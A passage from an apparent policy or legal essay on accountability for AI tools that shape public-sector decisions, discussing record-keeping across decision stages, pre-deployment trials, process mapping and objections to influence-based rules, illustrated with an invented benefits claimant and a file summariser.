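Some of these duties require records. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, propose that organisations design the whole decision process so that others can review it later. They borrow the idea from English administrative law, in which judges mostly examine how an official reached a decision rather than whether it was the best one. Their definition of automated decision-making includes systems that only produce information on which a person bases a decision "in whole or in part", so it covers Mr Hale's summariser.

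They divide the process into four stages, with records at each:

- Commissioning covers the reasons for buying the system, the contract and any impact assessment. Here the records could show who decided that caseworkers would get summaries, and whether anyone asked about omissions.
- Model building covers the data, the training and the tests, which might include a test on handwritten notes.
- Decision-making covers the system's inputs and outputs, what users see and what happens afterwards. For Mr Hale, this means the eight pages, the summary and the recommendation.
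- Investigation covers audits and disclosure to outsiders, such as a regulator or Mr Hale's lawyer.

The managers who commission a system are responsible for most of the first stage and its developers for much of the second. Managers and the people who use the system share responsibility for the third. Cobbe and colleagues insist that records of use should show what actually happened, since daily practice often departs from the official procedure. An agency can't meet that standard just by producing a policy that tells staff to read the whole file.

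Records help after something has gone wrong, but Ben Green (2021) wants government agencies to produce evidence before they start using an algorithm. He argues that rules requiring human oversight let vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm algorithms cause. Under his proposal, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show with empirical evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification democratically before the agency could adopt the tool.

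The invented benefits office would struggle at the first stage, because it would have to report that its caseworkers caught 15 of 60 faulty summaries, which is hard to present as working oversight. The second stage is more doubtful, since a public vote is a slow way to approve a summariser and most voters won't want to study error rates. Publishing the evidence would still give claimants' groups and journalists something to challenge. A trial before launch can also make the tool look better than it is, because staff may check more carefully while researchers are watching than they will two years later with a backlog. An agency would therefore need both Green's evidence and the continuing records that Cobbe and colleagues propose.

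Proposals from 2026 focus on the individual steps of a process. Dutta and Kanungo found that the measured bias of a search system varied from stage to stage. They want governance mechanisms for each stage because an audit of the whole system is not enough.

Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment*, draw the process as a map. Points stand for pieces of information, and arrows stand for the steps by which a person or a machine turns one piece into another. They used the method with an external auditor to assess a recruitment tool at a large public-sector organisation. The map covered both the provider's system and the deployer's recruitment process, so the assessors could trace a risk between the two. The paper examines how well the method worked for the assessors, and does not test whether it led to fairer recruitment.

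Mapping the steps of a decision can sometimes settle who made it, without any experiment. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) analyses a hiring process in which an AI system ranks applicants and a meeting considers only those above a cut-off. No person considers the applicants below it, so the AI alone excludes them. The people at the meeting exercise real judgment, but only about the applicants the AI let through. The method works less well in Mr Hale's case. The map includes a path from page 112 to the caseworker because she could open the file, but only records can show whether caseworkers ever do.

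In some settings, people use a developer's AI to make decisions without any agency involved. *From Information to Delegation* (2026) found that people who ask conversational AI about money mostly get help that shapes their judgment, and rarely let it carry out a transaction. It recommends that regulators evaluate how far AI shapes financial decisions as well as whether it executes them. In these cases the consumer takes the place of the official who signs the decision. The duties that the table assigns to the agency would have to fall on the developer, or nobody would have them.

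### Objections to rules about influence

If influence is enough to trigger legal duties, lawmakers could still attach different duties to different tools. Otherwise the same rules might cover every search box and spellchecker in an office, since both can affect a decision, and a spellchecker that changes "can" to "can't" could affect it a great deal. Lawmakers could require records from any tool that selects, summarises or rewrites material about a particular person, and require trials only for tools that prepare many serious decisions. A search box for the office handbook would fall outside both duties, while one that searches Mr Hale's file would have to keep records. Some borderline cases would remain, but a mistake about one would mean keeping some unnecessary records, which is a small burden.

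The time a trial takes is a stronger objection, especially for small bodies. An agency that handled 100,000 cases a year and saved 23 minutes on each would gain about 38,000 hours, so a trial that took 1,670 hours would use about 4 per cent of one year's saving. A council with 1,000 cases a year would need almost nine years to collect enough cases for the same trial. It would make more sense for the developer to organise one trial across many councils, and for each council to compare a few dozen summaries with the files.

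Cobbe and colleagues warn that recording everything about a process would require vast storage and could make the process harder to understand, because reviewers would have too much to search through. They also warn that the records could expose private information about vulnerable people and attract the interest of law enforcement agencies. They would therefore keep only records that are relevant and proportionate, and present them in a form that the likely readers can understand.

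Caseworkers might reasonably see some of these records as surveillance. A log of which pages each person opened, and for how long, would let a manager rank staff by reading speed. Recording what the system displayed avoids some of this danger, because it does not require anyone to watch the caseworker. An office that needs to know whether people open files could collect the data for a few weeks, remove the names and keep the results out of performance reviews. Permanent logs would probably be less accurate, since staff who know that managers count opened pages will open pages without reading them.

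Another worry is that if a developer, an agency and a caseworker share responsibility, nobody will be held responsible. At present, Mr Hale at least knows the name of the caseworker who refused him. That is a good reason to keep her duties while adding duties for the developer and the agency, and the law already allows for this. In Staub, the personnel officer's judgment and the supervisors' hostility could both be causes of one dismissal. The existing arrangement also dilutes responsibility, because the caseworker takes the blame for a fault that only the developer or the agency could have found.

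Organisations can also game a measure of influence. An agency that wants to find no influence could compare 200 files with summaries against 200 without. It would miss a real change of three percentage points about nine times in ten, and could then announce that it had found "no significant effect". Regulators could prevent this by asking for the range of effects consistent with the data. With 200 files in each group, that range extends about ten percentage points either side of the result, which is too wide to show that the summaries had no influence. An organisation that judges its own tool can also game a threshold by deciding that the tool falls just below it.

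Defenders of decision-based rules value their clarity. In comments on the European guidelines about Article 22, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2017), a think tank funded by a law firm and 56 companies, asked regulators to keep the article narrow. It said the article covers only decisions that are solely automated and have legal or similarly significant effects, in reply to the argument that any action on a set of data is a decision. Regulators were reading the article as a ban with three exceptions, and the centre feared that a broad ban would stop legitimate automation, such as the first sorting of thousands of job applications. It added that the GDPR's other duties would still protect people.

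The centre also objected to tests that depend on each person's circumstances, because an organisation would have to collect more personal data to apply them. The same objection applies to measuring influence, which requires data on claimants and staff.

These are good arguments about rules with severe consequences. If a law forbids or voids a decision, people need to know in advance whether it applies, and "the AI influenced it a good deal" is a poor guide. But a clear rule can also be easy to avoid. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership itself argued that human intervention can happen at any point in the process, may consist of reviewing how the algorithm works, and should take the decision outside Article 22. On that reading, an agency could avoid the article through a human step that doesn't involve page 112.

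The argument from clarity is also much weaker against a duty that depends only on whether someone used AI, such as California's duty to keep the first draft of a police report. A benefits agency can check whether its software summarised a file as easily as it can check who signed the refusal.
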